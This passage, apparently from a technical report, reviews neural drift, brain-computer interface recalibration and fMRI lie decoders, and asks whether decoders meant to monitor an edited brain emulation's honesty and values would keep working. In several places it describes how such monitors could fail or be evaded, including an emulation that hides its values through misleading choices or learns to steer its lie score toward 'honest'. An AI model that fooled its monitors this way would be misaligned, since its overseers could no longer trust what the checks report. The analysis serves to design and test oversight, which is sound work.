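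Peters and colleagues used statistics to separate drift from changes in behavior. Their mice walked around a figure-8 maze with their heads docked to a robotic arm, which recorded position, velocity, acceleration and force. The similarity between the population's activity in two sessions fell exponentially as the sessions got further apart, with a time constant (the time to fall to 37 percent of the starting value) of 9.5 sessions, or about 33 days. After the researchers removed the change they could predict from behavior, the time constant was 11.4 sessions, or about 40 days, so behavior explained some of the drift but most of it remained. The drift was also about equally fast everywhere in the maze, whereas behavior changed more in some places than others.

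Measurement error is also an unlikely explanation. The best evidence comes from the smell experiments, in which Schoonover and colleagues measured drift as the angle between the population's average responses to an odor on different days. The responses turned by 0.4° a day for odors that the mice smelled every day, and by 0.9° a day for unfamiliar odors, which they smelled every eight days. Both measurements came from the same neurons in the same sessions, so if the software had been losing track of cells, it should have affected both kinds of odor equally.

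Nobody has held the animal's internal state constant. Ordinary swings in alertness are easier to rule out as the cause of drift, because they would come and go while drift accumulates. A slow decline in motivation over several weeks would be harder to rule out. The cause matters less for a fixed decoder, since the work on disengaged mice suggests that a decoder calibrated on an attentive animal could fail on the same animal later that day, even without drift.

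### Which signals last longest

Drift is much slower in some brain areas than in others. The introduction to *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* cites evidence that responses to line orientation in the visual cortex are very stable for days or weeks, and that signals for learned movements in the motor cortex and for touch in the whisker area of the cortex are mostly stable too. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that orderly wiring keeps such areas stable. In the visual cortex, neighboring inputs carry information about neighboring parts of the scene, so when a neuron loses a synapse, its replacement probably carries a similar signal. The smell cortex receives its inputs in no apparent order, so a replacement there could carry an unrelated signal.

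The type of brain area doesn't by itself determine how long a signal stays stable, because one population of neurons can carry several signals with different lifetimes. The retrosplenial cortex, toward the back of the brain, is involved in navigation and memory. In the retrosplenial study, mice had to choose an action based on their context. The neurons' signals for the context and the trial's outcome stayed more stable across days than their signals for the motor choice. Context signals seem to be durable in the hippocampus as well. After enough time, two hippocampal maps of the same environment can differ as much as maps of two different environments, but *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* reports that the information about context survives.

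The parietal data don't fit a general ranking of signals by durability, with context at the top and movement at the bottom. Driscoll and colleagues picked out the 20 parietal cells whose relationship to behavior had been the most consistent over time. A decoder that used these cells did poorly for most of the trial, while the mouse was seeing or remembering the color of the walls. It did well in the last stretch, when the mouse was making its turn, and continued to do so for weeks. The cells with the least consistent relationships were better at identifying the trial early on, and they tended to respond more to the features that the mouse had learned. So the signal around the movement was the durable one in the parietal cortex, although the choice signal was the fragile one in the retrosplenial cortex.

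Researchers therefore have to measure a decoder's lifetime separately for each signal and each brain area. A movement decoder that had lasted for a year would reveal very little about how long a lie decoder would last, even if both read the same neurons.

### Causes and pace

Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear all the time, and random changes in them would be enough to produce drift. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) describes a computer model of the mouse's smell cortex in which each synapse grows or shrinks by a random proportion of its current strength. The model reproduced the drift that Schoonover's group had measured, and the overall statistics of the population stayed the same, as they did in the mice. This result doesn't establish that random synaptic change is what causes drift in real brains.

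The main alternative to synaptic change as an explanation for drift is a change in excitability, meaning how readily a neuron fires in response to a given input. A neuron whose excitability falls may drop out of the code even though its synapses are intact. In virtual-reality experiments by Dombeck's laboratory, excitability was the best predictor of how much a place cell would drift, with more excitable cells drifting less. This is a correlation, and something else could be making cells both excitable and stable.

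In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) inhibited granule cells in the dentate gyrus while mice revisited familiar virtual environments. The dentate gyrus is a part of the hippocampus upstream of CA1, where most studies of place cells record. Inhibiting the granule cells markedly reduced drift in CA1, so at least some drift depends on the input a region receives and not only on noise within it. If the same holds in an emulation, an edit to one region could change how fast the code drifts in another, and a decoder could lose accuracy sooner even if the neurons it reads were not edited.

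Many researchers suspect that drift is a side effect of learning, with each new experience changing some of the synapses that support older codes. Schoonover and colleagues compare the smell cortex to a scratch pad that the animal keeps overwriting, and daily exposure to an odor may slow drift by rewriting the same entry. Other evidence is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of this idea. When two of Driscoll's mice learned new wall patterns in addition to black and white, the code changed faster within a session, but the rate of drift from day to day stayed the same. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv tested the effect of new experiences in a different setting. Judging by the title of their paper, *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, these experiences limited drift.

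Cells that responded to the new wall patterns were more likely than average to have responded to the old patterns in the preceding days, so new learning tended to involve cells already in use. Adding a memory to an emulation through its ordinary learning mechanisms might likewise alter cells on which an existing decoder depended.

Drift is also uneven over time. GoodSmith and colleagues found that it was concentrated around the transitions between episodes. In *Sleep stages antagonistically modulate reactivation drift* (2025), Bollmann, Baracskay and colleagues followed groups of rat hippocampal cells that became active together again during rest. Slow-wave sleep sped up the reorganization of these groups, and REM sleep counteracted it. The code can evidently change during sleep, when the animal isn't doing the task.

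Individual cells often change their tuning suddenly. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) examined how correlations between pairs of neurons arose. These correlations should build up over several sessions if tuning shifts gradually, but appear at nearly full strength if a cell suddenly adopts a new tuning. In a model that mixed the two processes, sudden jumps accounted for 74 percent of the changes in the parietal cortex and 58 percent in the visual cortex, where drift is slower. The difference between the two areas could well be chance (p = 0.13), and Micou and O'Leary call the comparison preliminary. Jumps in single cells are compatible with the smooth decline seen in the population, because only a few cells jump on any given day.

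These jumps, or at least the drift they add up to, are not entirely independent of one another. Peters and colleagues recorded four areas of the cortex at once, covering vision, touch, movement and navigation, and all four drifted at about the same speed. When one area had changed more or less than expected between two sessions, the others tended to have done the same, even after the researchers accounted for behavior. Part of this may be because the experimenters moved the reward from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session, which could have affected every area together. But if the finding holds up, it weakens the safeguard of training decoders on several brain areas and trusting the result as long as they agree, because that works only if the decoders don't all go out of date at the same time.

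In the same recordings, the drift was consistent with a rotation of the whole population's activity, which changes what individual neurons do but preserves the distances between the patterns for different places in the maze. If so, rotating the new activity back might make the old decoder work again. This would not work in the smell cortex, because the relationships between the patterns for different odors drifted too.

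### How downstream circuits may keep up

Schoonover's group paired an odor with a foot shock in some mice. The mice learned to retreat from that odor and still did so 17 days later. Over the same period, responses to that odor in the smell cortex drifted about as fast as responses to neutral odors. Checking whether the mice still retreated would therefore not have revealed that a fixed odor decoder was losing accuracy by the day.

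One explanation is that the behavior doesn't depend on the drifting code. The olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose, has stable responses and sends them to several other regions, so the mouse may use one of those to recognize the odor. This explanation is less plausible for the parietal cortex, because inhibiting it disrupted the task. A fixed readout there would have kept performance above chance, but the mice were nearly perfect. More likely, the circuits that receive the drifting signals adjust along with them.

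Theorists have proposed several ways a downstream circuit could keep reading a drifting population. One is error correction, as in the learning rule that Rule and colleagues tried. When the mouse turns the wrong way or bumps into a wall, the mismatch between what it expected and what happened adjusts the synapses. Another is Hebbian learning, which needs no error signal and strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides of it are active together. Suppose a downstream cell fires on trials with white walls because 100 parietal cells drive it. One of them drops out, and a new one begins to respond to white walls. The other 99 still make the downstream cell fire, so the new cell is active at the same time as the downstream cell, and the synapse between them strengthens. The new cell replaces the old one before the downstream cell's response changes noticeably. A third mechanism, homeostatic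 plasticity, keeps each cell's overall activity near a set level, which would stop the readout from fading or growing out of control as its inputs change. Micou and O'Leary cite modeling work in which Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity, together or separately, maintained a stable readout. Replaying old activity during rest could also help by refreshing connections that the animal hasn't used lately. Whether real brains use any of these methods against drift is still unknown, because nobody has recorded a drifting population and the circuit that reads it for long enough to see the circuit adjust to the drift.

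A decoder outside the brain does not adjust to drift unless someone designs it to. Stable behavior is therefore poor evidence that such a decoder still works, because the animal's own readouts may have adjusted while the decoder's weights stayed fixed.

Micou and O'Leary simulated a best case for an outside decoder that adjusts itself in the same way, without labels. Each model neuron had a preferred direction, which the decoder learned from labelled data on the first day. After that it received only neural activity. Neurons with similar preferred directions tend to fire together, so when a cell began firing with a different group, the decoder used that change to estimate the cell's new preferred direction. It remained accurate long after a fixed decoder had fallen to chance, and it did better with more neurons. It also handled sudden jumps better than gradual shifts, because small shifts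 are hard to distinguish from noise. Its errors still accumulated, because each day's estimates started from those of the day before.

The method depends on most of the code staying the same from one day to the next. Correlations between neurons show only how their preferences differ from each other. If every cell's preferred direction turned by 30° overnight, the correlations would not change, and the decoder would be wrong by 30° without any sign of the error in the activity. Natural drift rarely causes this because it changes a minority of cells at a time and leaves the rest as a reference, but an edit to an emulation could change all of them at once.

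## How brain-computer interfaces detect and repair outdated decoders

Engineers have dealt with outdated decoders in brain-computer interfaces for about twenty years. These interfaces let people with paralysis move a cursor or produce speech by trying to move or speak. When the decoder goes out of date, the cursor veers off course or the wrong words appear, and the user has to stop and recalibrate. Researchers have found several ways to detect and repair the problem without interrupting the user, and some need no labels. Whether these would work on an edited emulation depends mostly on where each method's information comes from.

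### From neural activity to a cursor or a sentence

Most of these studies use Utah arrays, 4-millimeter squares with about a hundred silicon needles that a surgeon inserts into the surface of the cortex. Each needle picks up spikes from one or a few nearby neurons. *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration* (Muirhead, Layard Horsfall et al., 2024) describes how the first person with such an array gained control of a cursor. The participant imagined tracking a cursor that a technician was moving on a screen. Some neurons fired more when the participant imagined moving up, and others when the participant imagined moving down. A neuron's tuning is this relationship between its firing and the intended direction. The researchers fitted weights that turned the firing rates into a cursor velocity, let the participant steer, and refined the weights with the new data.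 They had to repeat this at the start of every session, even if the task was the same as the day before.

Speech decoders have an extra stage, a language model. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, recorded from 256 electrodes in the speech area of the motor cortex of a man with ALS, which had left him paralyzed and very hard to understand. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is trying to make. The language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. This corrects many of the network's mistakes, because few sequences of sounds form words and few sequences of words form plausible sentences.

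### Hardware faults and changes in the brain

Some of the changes that make these decoders inaccurate come from the hardware. If an array moves slightly, its needles pick up different neurons. Electrodes also degrade, scar tissue grows around them and nearby neurons die, so signal quality starts to decline within months of surgery. In the first person to receive Neuralink's flexible electrode threads, some threads pulled out of the brain. *Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Stable Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Farshchian, Gallego and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that about 40 percent of the neurons an array records are different after two weeks.

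Other changes come from the brain. Neurons change their tuning, as they also do in mice, and users change their strategy. The man with ALS made sounds when he tried to speak, but later switched to moving his face silently because it was less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In tests with sentences shown on a screen, accuracy was above 99 percent when he vocalized and 96.5 percent when he spoke silently. Card and colleagues think this may be because the two strategies produce different neural activity.

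An emulation would have no electrodes to move or corrode, and its software could read the same model neurons every time, so a decoder would go out of date only if the emulated brain changed. This removes much of the problem that brain-computer interface engineers face, but it also makes their successes less relevant, because many of their repairs compensate for changes in which neurons the electrodes record.

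### Five years of recordings from one man

Wilson and colleagues measured how quickly decoders go out of date in T5, a man with a spinal cord injury and two electrode arrays in the hand area of his motor cortex. In 73 sessions over five years, he tried to move a cursor to targets on a screen. For each pair of sessions, they trained a linear decoder on the earlier one and tested it on the later one. They scored the decoders by R², the share of the variation in the true direction to the target that the decoder's output accounts for. A perfect decoder scores 1, one that always outputs the average direction scores 0, and a decoder that does worse than that scores below 0.

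The recordings changed in two main ways. In a baseline shift, a channel's average firing rate rises or falls but its response to direction stays the same. This is the uniform shift described earlier, and it makes the cursor drift constantly in one direction. In one example, the old decoder's R² on a later session was −0.21, but it rose to 0.23 when the researchers updated the average firing rates and kept the same weights. In a tuning change, channels respond to different directions than before, or respond more weakly, so the coding directions rotate. In another pair of sessions, the old decoder's R² was −0.02 even with updated averages, but a new decoder reached 0.53 because the activity still contained information that the old weights no longer picked up.

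Baseline shifts can appear within minutes. Wilson and colleagues measured the constant drift as a fraction of the cursor velocity produced when T5 was pushing hardest. This fraction averaged 0.24 on held-out data from the same session and had a median of about 0.79 after one to two weeks, which is enough to make control nearly impossible. Over the same interval, the median angle between decoder weights rose from 41° to 71°, and the median R² fell from 0.39 to 0.21.

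Most of the 41° is probably fitting error, since the two decoders came from different parts of the same session, when the tuning should have been nearly the same. If every fit is equally noisy, we can correct for this error by dividing the cosine of 71° by the cosine of 41°, which gives about 0.43, the cosine of 64°. By this rough estimate, T5's tuning did rotate a long way in two weeks. He may be unusual, because Wilson and colleagues cite a study in which fixed linear decoders worked in monkeys for hundreds of days.

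### Supervised recalibration and mean updating

The most dependable repair is supervised recalibration. The user tries to move to a series of targets chosen by the software, which then refits the decoder's weights using the target positions as labels. Recalibration can correct any change that leaves enough information in the neural activity, but the user can't use the device for anything else during it.

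Mean updating is much less disruptive. The software keeps a running average of each channel's firing rate, or of the decoder's output, and subtracts it. This repairs baseline shifts without labels because people move the cursor left about as often as right, so their average intended movement over several minutes is close to zero. A constant drift to the left is therefore almost certainly an error.

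That assumption may not hold for a lie decoder. In the earlier worked example, honest answers score 0 on average, lies score 2, and the decoder catches 37 percent of lies. Suppose 10 percent of the emulation's answers are lies before an edit and 50 percent are lies afterwards, and the edit doesn't affect the code. The average score rises from 0.2 to 1. Mean updating would treat this rise as a baseline shift and subtract 0.8 from every score. The decoder was still working before this correction, but afterwards it would catch only 13 percent of lies.

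### Realigning new activity with the old

Mean updating can't correct a tuning change, so several groups have tried to map new activity back into the old coordinates and keep using the old decoder. This approach relies on neurons in the motor cortex not varying independently. Perhaps ten shared patterns account for most of the variation across a hundred or more channels. If these patterns keep their relationship to movement, it doesn't matter much which neurons the electrodes record.

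Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, developed a realignment method that uses factor analysis, a standard technique for finding shared patterns. It works as follows:

1. On the first day, the software finds the shared patterns and fits a decoder that reads how strongly each pattern is active.
2. On a later day, it finds the patterns again. They may come out rotated relative to the first day's.
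3. It selects the channels whose relationship to the patterns seems to have changed least.
4. It calculates the rotation or reflection that best matches those channels' new relationships to their old ones, a calculation called a Procrustes alignment.
5. It applies the result to all the new activity and passes this to the old decoder.

The method doesn't need to know what the user intended. Degenhart and colleagues report that it restored good control across several days and sometimes did better than supervised recalibration. The method needs enough stable channels in step 3. A small edit to an emulation would leave many neurons unchanged to serve as a reference. The engineers would know which neurons they had edited, but not which others the edit had affected indirectly.

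Another method, canonical correlation analysis, finds the linear transformations that make patterns of activity over time on two days as similar as possible. Each moment on one day needs a counterpart on the other, so researchers pair movements to the same target. Farshchian and colleagues point out that this amounts to a supervised calibration task, and that everyday movements are too irregular to pair.

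They therefore tried matching only the distributions of activity on the two days. In the simplest version, software adjusts the new activity until its means and covariances match the old ones. Their more powerful version, ADAN, trains two neural networks against each other: an aligner, which transforms the new firing rates, and a discriminator. The discriminator is first trained to compress and reconstruct activity from the first day, so it reconstructs activity badly if that activity doesn't resemble the first day's. It then learns to maximize the difference in reconstruction error between the two days, while the aligner learns to transform the new activity so that the discriminator can reconstruct it well. Once the aligner succeeds, the transformed activity has roughly the same distribution as the original.

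Farshchian and colleagues tested these methods on one monkey in five sessions over 16 days, using a decoder that predicted muscle activity. ADAN did better than both the simpler distribution matching and canonical correlation analysis, although it had no information about which movements matched. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* reports that adversarial methods and the factor-analysis method also worked when monkeys moved a cursor between random targets, with movements that varied in length, direction and speed.

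*Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (2025) introduced a newer method, NoMAD, to avoid frequent recalibration with new labels. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes NoMAD as mapping changing neural data onto a consistent set of dynamics, the rules by which one pattern of activity leads to another. Dynamics provide more information for alignment than the distribution of activity alone, because two sets of activity can have the same distribution but move through it in a different order. According to Wilson and colleagues, the NoMAD research also found that ADAN and the factor-analysis method did poorly when monkeys reached from a central point to surrounding targets.

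Symmetry is a likely reason. When someone moves a cursor in all directions equally often, the activity in the most important patterns can form a roughly circular cloud. A circle looks the same after any rotation, so software that matches only the cloud's shape can't detect whether "up" has become "left". A preference decoder could have the same problem. If an emulation prefers the left-hand option about as often as the right-hand one, the activity for the two preferences may be distributed symmetrically, and a realignment could swap them. The decoder would then report every preference backwards, even though the new distribution matched the old one perfectly.

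### Inferring the user's target

Wilson and colleagues built software that estimates what the user was aiming for and uses those estimates as labels for refitting the decoder. An earlier version of this idea, retrospective target inference, waits until the user selects something on the screen, then labels the preceding few seconds as an attempt to reach that spot. The new version can also use data from periods when the user isn't selecting anything.

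It uses a hidden Markov model, which estimates a sequence of states that nobody can observe from evidence that somebody can. Here the hidden state is the target, which the model places in one of 400 squares on the screen. The evidence is the cursor's position and velocity. The model makes three assumptions:

1. The target rarely changes. From one 20-millisecond step to the next, it stays in the same square with a probability of 0.999.
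2. The cursor tends to move toward the target, though not exactly, because the decoder is noisy.
3. The cursor's direction is a poorer guide when it is close to the target, since small changes in position then cause large changes in angle.

The software uses these assumptions to calculate the most likely sequence of targets and the probability that each one is correct. It labels the neural activity at each step with the direction from the cursor to the inferred target, then refits the decoder, giving more weight to the labels that are more likely to be correct.

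Wilson and colleagues compared the hidden Markov method with the factor-analysis method and ADAN on 239 pairs of T5's old sessions in which mean updating alone had given acceptable results. Mean updating reached a median of 78 percent of supervised recalibration's score, and each of the three methods reached about 90 percent. Averaging the outputs of the hidden Markov and factor-analysis methods raised this to 96 percent. But all three methods got worse as the tuning rotated further, and they seemed to fail completely beyond about 90°. An edit that caused such a large rotation in one step would be outside the range of every method they tested.

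### Why realignment errors accumulate

Since small changes were easier to repair, Wilson and colleagues tried a chain of small repairs, each from one day to the next. They tested this on a simulated user whose tuning drifted at about T5's rate for 60 days. By the end, the user took an average of 9.6 seconds to reach a target with a fixed decoder, close to the 10-second limit, and 1.5 seconds with supervised recalibration.

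| Method | Time per target after one repair on day 60 | Time per target after daily repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Factor-analysis realignment | 8.6 s | About 3 s |
| Target inference from selections | 8.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Target inference with a hidden Markov model | 7.9 s | 1.5 s |

Daily realignment gave usable control on average, but in some simulated runs the cursor became completely uncontrollable. Each day's alignment is slightly wrong, and the next day's alignment builds on it. If each alignment is off by 3° in a random direction, the total error after 60 days will typically be about 23° (3 times the square root of 60). Later alignments can't undo this error because the neural activity contains no record of the original coordinates. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this by letting the errors build up to at least 70° and then applying each method. With plenty of data, realignment at best stopped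 adding to the error, whereas both kinds of target inference reduced it to well below its starting value.

Target inference can do this because the user watches the cursor. Suppose the decoder has rotated 20° clockwise and the user wants to reach a target at the top of the screen. The cursor veers right, so the user pushes left and reaches the target by a curved path. The software can then infer that the target was at the top, label the activity along the way with the correct directions, and remove the 20° error when it refits the decoder. Each day's labels come from where the cursor ended up, so the previous day's errors don't carry over. This explains why the method did no better than realignment on T5's old sessions. In those recordings, T5 was correcting the errors of the decoder he was using at the time, not those of the decoder being tested.

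Inference from selections works only if the user still has some control of the cursor. When Wilson and colleagues weakened the neural signal in the simulation, this method became worse than realignment because the user could rarely hold the cursor on a target long enough to select it. The hidden Markov method performed better because it also used the cursor's path.

T5 then used the hidden Markov method for a month without supervised recalibration. It outperformed both a fixed decoder with updated averages and the factor-analysis method, which often did no better than the fixed decoder. The fixed decoder's performance fluctuated rather than declining steadily. T5 needed 6.8 seconds per target with it on day 14 but only 3.6 seconds on day 28, apparently because his neural activity had moved back toward its original state.

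The success of chaining suggests that engineers could edit an emulation in many small steps and repair the decoder after each one. Each step might be small enough for realignment to work, but without an outside source of labels, errors would still add up across the steps.

### Estimating a decoder's failure without labels

*Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) introduces MINDFUL, a score that helps detect when a cursor decoder needs repair. It estimates how badly the decoder is performing without using the target positions, by comparing the latest 60 seconds of activity with activity from a time when the decoder worked well. The comparison uses nine numbers for each 20-millisecond step: the strengths of the five main patterns in the neural activity, and the horizontal and vertical velocities that the decoder produced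 at that step and the one before.

Let μ₁ and Σ₁ be the mean and covariance of these numbers in the reference data, μ₂ and Σ₂ the mean and covariance in the latest 60 seconds, and k the number of features, here nine. The score is

D = ½ [tr(Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁) + (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀΣ₂⁻¹(μ₂ − μ₁) − k + ln(det Σ₂ / det Σ₁)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions, a standard measure of how much distributions differ. The trace (tr) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the determinant (det) measures the overall spread of the activity. The term with μ₂ − μ₁ grows as the mean moves, and the others grow as the spread or the correlations change. If nothing has changed, D is zero. With a single feature, moving the mean by one standard deviation gives a D of 0.5, and doubling the variance gives about 0.1.

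Pun and colleagues tested the score on two people who kept using fixed decoders. One man, T11, used a fixed decoder for 15 sessions over 142 days. They measured his error as the angle between the direction the cursor moved and the direction to the target, so random movement would give an average of 90°. His error averaged about 27° for the first three months and 88° in the later sessions. T5 used a fixed decoder for six sessions over 28 days, and his error rose from about 40° in the first three sessions to 59° in the last three. The correlation between D and the median angle error was 0.93 for T11 and 0.72 for T5.

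These results are impressive for a method that never uses the target positions, but the correlations probably overstate how well the method would work on new data. Pun and colleagues tried several sets of features, and these figures come from the best one. T11's sessions also fell into a long good period and a later bad one, so a score that only distinguished the two periods would have correlated strongly with his error. For T11, the decoder's velocity output alone, without the neural activity, gave a correlation of only 0.46, so it was a much poorer guide to when his decoder was failing.

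The method also makes several assumptions:

- The reference data must come from a period when the decoder worked. In the main analysis, Pun and colleagues used only moments when the angle error was below 4°, which they could identify because they knew the targets. For T11, the score still tracked performance when the reference came from ordinary web browsing, with no selection by error.
- The user must be doing roughly the same mix of things in both periods. A window shorter than 60 seconds may contain more movements in one direction than another, which changes the distribution even if the decoder is fine.
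- Somebody must decide what score is too high. D reached about 2.75 for T11 but only about 0.9 for T5, so each user needs a separate threshold, which someone has to set using data on that user's actual errors.
- Another method must deal with baseline shifts, because the software removes changes in average firing rates before it calculates the score.

When a cursor misbehaves, people may also push harder, pause, or try a different strategy. Pun and colleagues acknowledge that these reactions could enlarge the change in neural activity, so part of the correlation may come from users noticing the failure. An emulation that can't see its lie decoder's output would not react this way, so the same method might give a weaker signal.

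An engineer could calculate D for an edited emulation and check the decoder if D was high. But many edits would raise D because they moved activity in directions the decoder ignores or changed the emulation's values as intended. A low D would not guarantee that the decoder still worked. If an edit swapped the activity for lies and honest answers, as in the earlier example with swapped scores, D would stay at zero. A low D is also weak evidence that a repair succeeded if the repair matched the two distributions, because matching them lowers D whether or not it restores the correct meaning.

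### Decoders that lasted for years

Some decoders have stayed accurate for much longer than T5's recordings would suggest. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) trained six monkeys to reach from a central point to surrounding targets and recorded from three areas of the cortex for up to two years. Decoders that read the recorded channels directly became much less accurate over time. After the researchers used canonical correlation analysis to align the patterns of activity shared across neurons, a decoder trained on one day predicted hand movements on another day almost as well as a decoder trained on that other day.

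Gallego and colleagues got similar results in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. In one example, a classifier predicted which of eight targets a monkey was about to reach for. It was right 73 percent of the time on the day it was trained. On another day, it was right 54 percent of the time with alignment and 23 percent without it, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. Alignment can't make just any two sets of activity agree. When they distorted the patterns nonlinearly, alignment and decoding both got much worse.

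Gallego and colleagues explain their results by proposing that the monkeys' underlying activity stayed the same while the electrodes sampled different neurons. If they are right, the study mainly shows how to correct for a changing sample, a problem that an emulation wouldn't have. An edit would alter the underlying activity, and they expected that no linear transformation could compensate for a fundamental change in it. They also warn that activity in areas further from movement, such as the prefrontal cortex, may be less stable because it depends on internal states as well as behavior.

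In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to two people who imagined moving an arm to follow a cursor. The recordings covered 1,106 days for the first participant and 871 for the second. The table shows how often a classifier picked the correct direction, averaged over all pairs of days. There were four possible directions for the first participant and eight for the second.

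| Brain area | Raw activity | Aligned activity | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodmann area 5 (first participant) | 35% | 64% | 25% |
| Anterior intraparietal area (first participant) | 35% | 51% | 25% |
| Junction of the postcentral and intraparietal sulci (second participant) | 26% | 46% | 12.5% |

The gain in area 5, which is closely involved in controlling the limbs, was nearly twice that in the anterior intraparietal area, which Bashford and colleagues consider more cognitive. After a long break in the experiment, the representation had also changed in the intraparietal area but not in area 5. This is only a hint, because it comes from two areas in one person, but it agrees with the warning from the monkey study. Activity related to values and deception is presumably even further removed from movement.

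Both studies did the alignment after recording had finished, and Bashford and colleagues note that their method needs the whole data set, so it couldn't run on a working device. It also needs comparable trials on both days. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* shows how much matched behavior can contribute, because the same procedure revealed similar dynamics in different animals performing the same task. A laboratory could pair an emulation's answers before and after an edit by asking the same questions. But to align the activity for a lie, it would have to know that the emulation was lying both times, which is what the decoder is supposed to detect.

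Decoders that use coarser recordings can keep working without any alignment. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* used ultrasound to measure the activity of small patches of monkeys' parietal cortex and predict where the animals would look. Without retraining, decoding stayed above chance for more than 900 days in one monkey and more than 100 in another. Muirhead and colleagues similarly note that recordings from the brain's surface, which average over many neurons, are more stable than those from needle electrodes but may contain less information. For the same reason, a decoder that read averages over large groups of an emulation's neurons might work better after small edits, but it would also be more likely to miss a signal that only a few cells carried. A safety monitor would also need to do more than stay above chance.

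The best evidence that a decoder can remain useful in daily life comes from the man with ALS. He used his interface at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, without researchers present, and kept a full-time job with its help. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53 percent as exactly right without correction, corrected another 13 percent himself, and rated 26 percent as mostly correct.

The participant's neural signals were unusually stable. On three of the four arrays, Card and colleagues compared how strongly each electrode's signal changed during speech on different days, and the cosine similarity stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. The software also kept retraining the speech decoder in the background. After he had spoken five or six sentences on a new day, it began to learn an adjustment specific to that day. It trained on about two-thirds of the new sentences,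 mixed with data from earlier days, and adopted a new version only if it did better on the remaining sentences. Between sessions, researchers retrained the decoder for longer, taking the labels from sentences he had read from a screen and everyday sentences he had confirmed as correct.

### What the user contributes

All the methods that kept an interface accurate by retraining it used information from outside the neural activity. A person using a cursor sees each miss and steers back, and the cursor's eventual position shows which target they intended. A person using a speech interface reads the decoded sentence and marks it right or wrong. The task also limits what the user could have meant, because a target must be on the screen and a sentence must consist of words.

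The speech interface shows why limits of this kind can't replace the user's feedback. The language model produces fluent English even when the phoneme estimates are poor. One of its outputs was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which the man rated as mostly correct. Only his rating showed that the sentence contained an error, because a stranger couldn't tell from reading it whether any words were wrong.

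Nobody can correct a value decoder in the same way. If it outputs a preference of 7 when the true value is 3, there is no visible mistake, such as a missed target or an odd sentence, to reveal the error. The emulation's choices provide some information, but they show only which option it took, not how strongly it preferred that option, and an emulation that wanted to hide its values could make misleading choices. The laboratory could ask the emulation whether the decoder's output was right, but that would mean relying on the emulation's honesty, which the decoder was built to avoid.

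Showing the emulation its own lie score could make the decoder worse. T5 wanted his cursor to go where he intended, so his corrections were good labels. An emulation that wanted to hide its lies might learn to steer the score toward "honest", as T5 steered his cursor. Pun and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys produced new patterns of neural activity to regain control after researchers altered a decoder, so brains can learn from feedback to change a decoder's output. If the software treated the emulation's steering as a correction and retrained on it, each update would make the decoder more likely to score lies as honest.

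## Value and deception decoders when preferences or memories change

Researchers have also built decoders for deception, value, mood and pain. Very few have fitted one of these decoders, changed what the animal or person wanted or remembered, and then applied the same decoder again. Otherwise, we have to infer from the neurons' behavior whether an old decoder would have been accurate.

### What a deception decoder detects

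In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) gave people a financial reason to lie and let them decide whether to, whereas in many brain-imaging studies of lying the experimenter tells people when to lie. The participants played two games in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

On each trial, the participant saw two ways of dividing money with another player, for example $10 for the participant and $7 for the other player, or the reverse. The participant then sent a message recommending one option to the other player, who chose without seeing the amounts. In the deception game, the message claimed that the recommended option would earn the other player more, so recommending the selfish option meant lying. In the control game, the message said "I prefer that you choose option A" or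 the same for B, so a participant could be selfish without lying. Participants recommended the selfish option 62 percent of the time in the control game and 55 percent of the time in the deception game.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear decoder on data from 32 people playing the deception game and tested it on a 33rd, repeating this for each person. When they gave it one average brain image of a person lying and one of the same person telling the truth, it distinguished the two 79 percent of the time. On single messages, its AUC was only 0.566. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold that flagged 1 percent of true messages would catch about 2 percent of lies.

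They then applied the same decoder to the control game, in which nobody could lie. It separated selfish from generous messages almost as well as it had separated lies from truths, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance. It couldn't distinguish lies from the control game's selfish messages at all. Most of what it detected was apparently common to both games, such as self-interest or the arousal from breaking a social norm.

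To remove the shared signal, Lee and colleagues measured how the activity of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue in the scan, varied with selfish choices in the control game. If C is the list of these values and b is the list of the decoder's weights, the corrected weights are

b − λ (C·b / C·C) C

The fraction measures how far b points along C, and λ sets how much of that component to subtract. When λ is 1, the new weights are perpendicular to C, so a change in activity along C does not affect the decoder's output. The researchers tuned λ so that the decoder could no longer predict choices in the control game.

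| Task, on single messages | AUC of original decoder | AUC of corrected decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Lie or truth, deception game | 0.566 | 0.560 |
| Selfish or generous, control game | 0.554 | About 0.5 |
| Lie or selfish message without a lie | About 0.5 | 0.533 |

An AUC of 0.533 is far too low for a practical lie detector, but it is evidence of some signal in the scans that separates lying from selfishness. Simpler corrections didn't isolate it. For instance, leaving out the voxels that tracked selfishness also removed much of the signal for lying, because the same voxels often carried both. After the correction that produced the 0.533, the left occipital pole, a visual area, could no longer predict lies, while the superior frontal gyrus kept some of its ability to do so.

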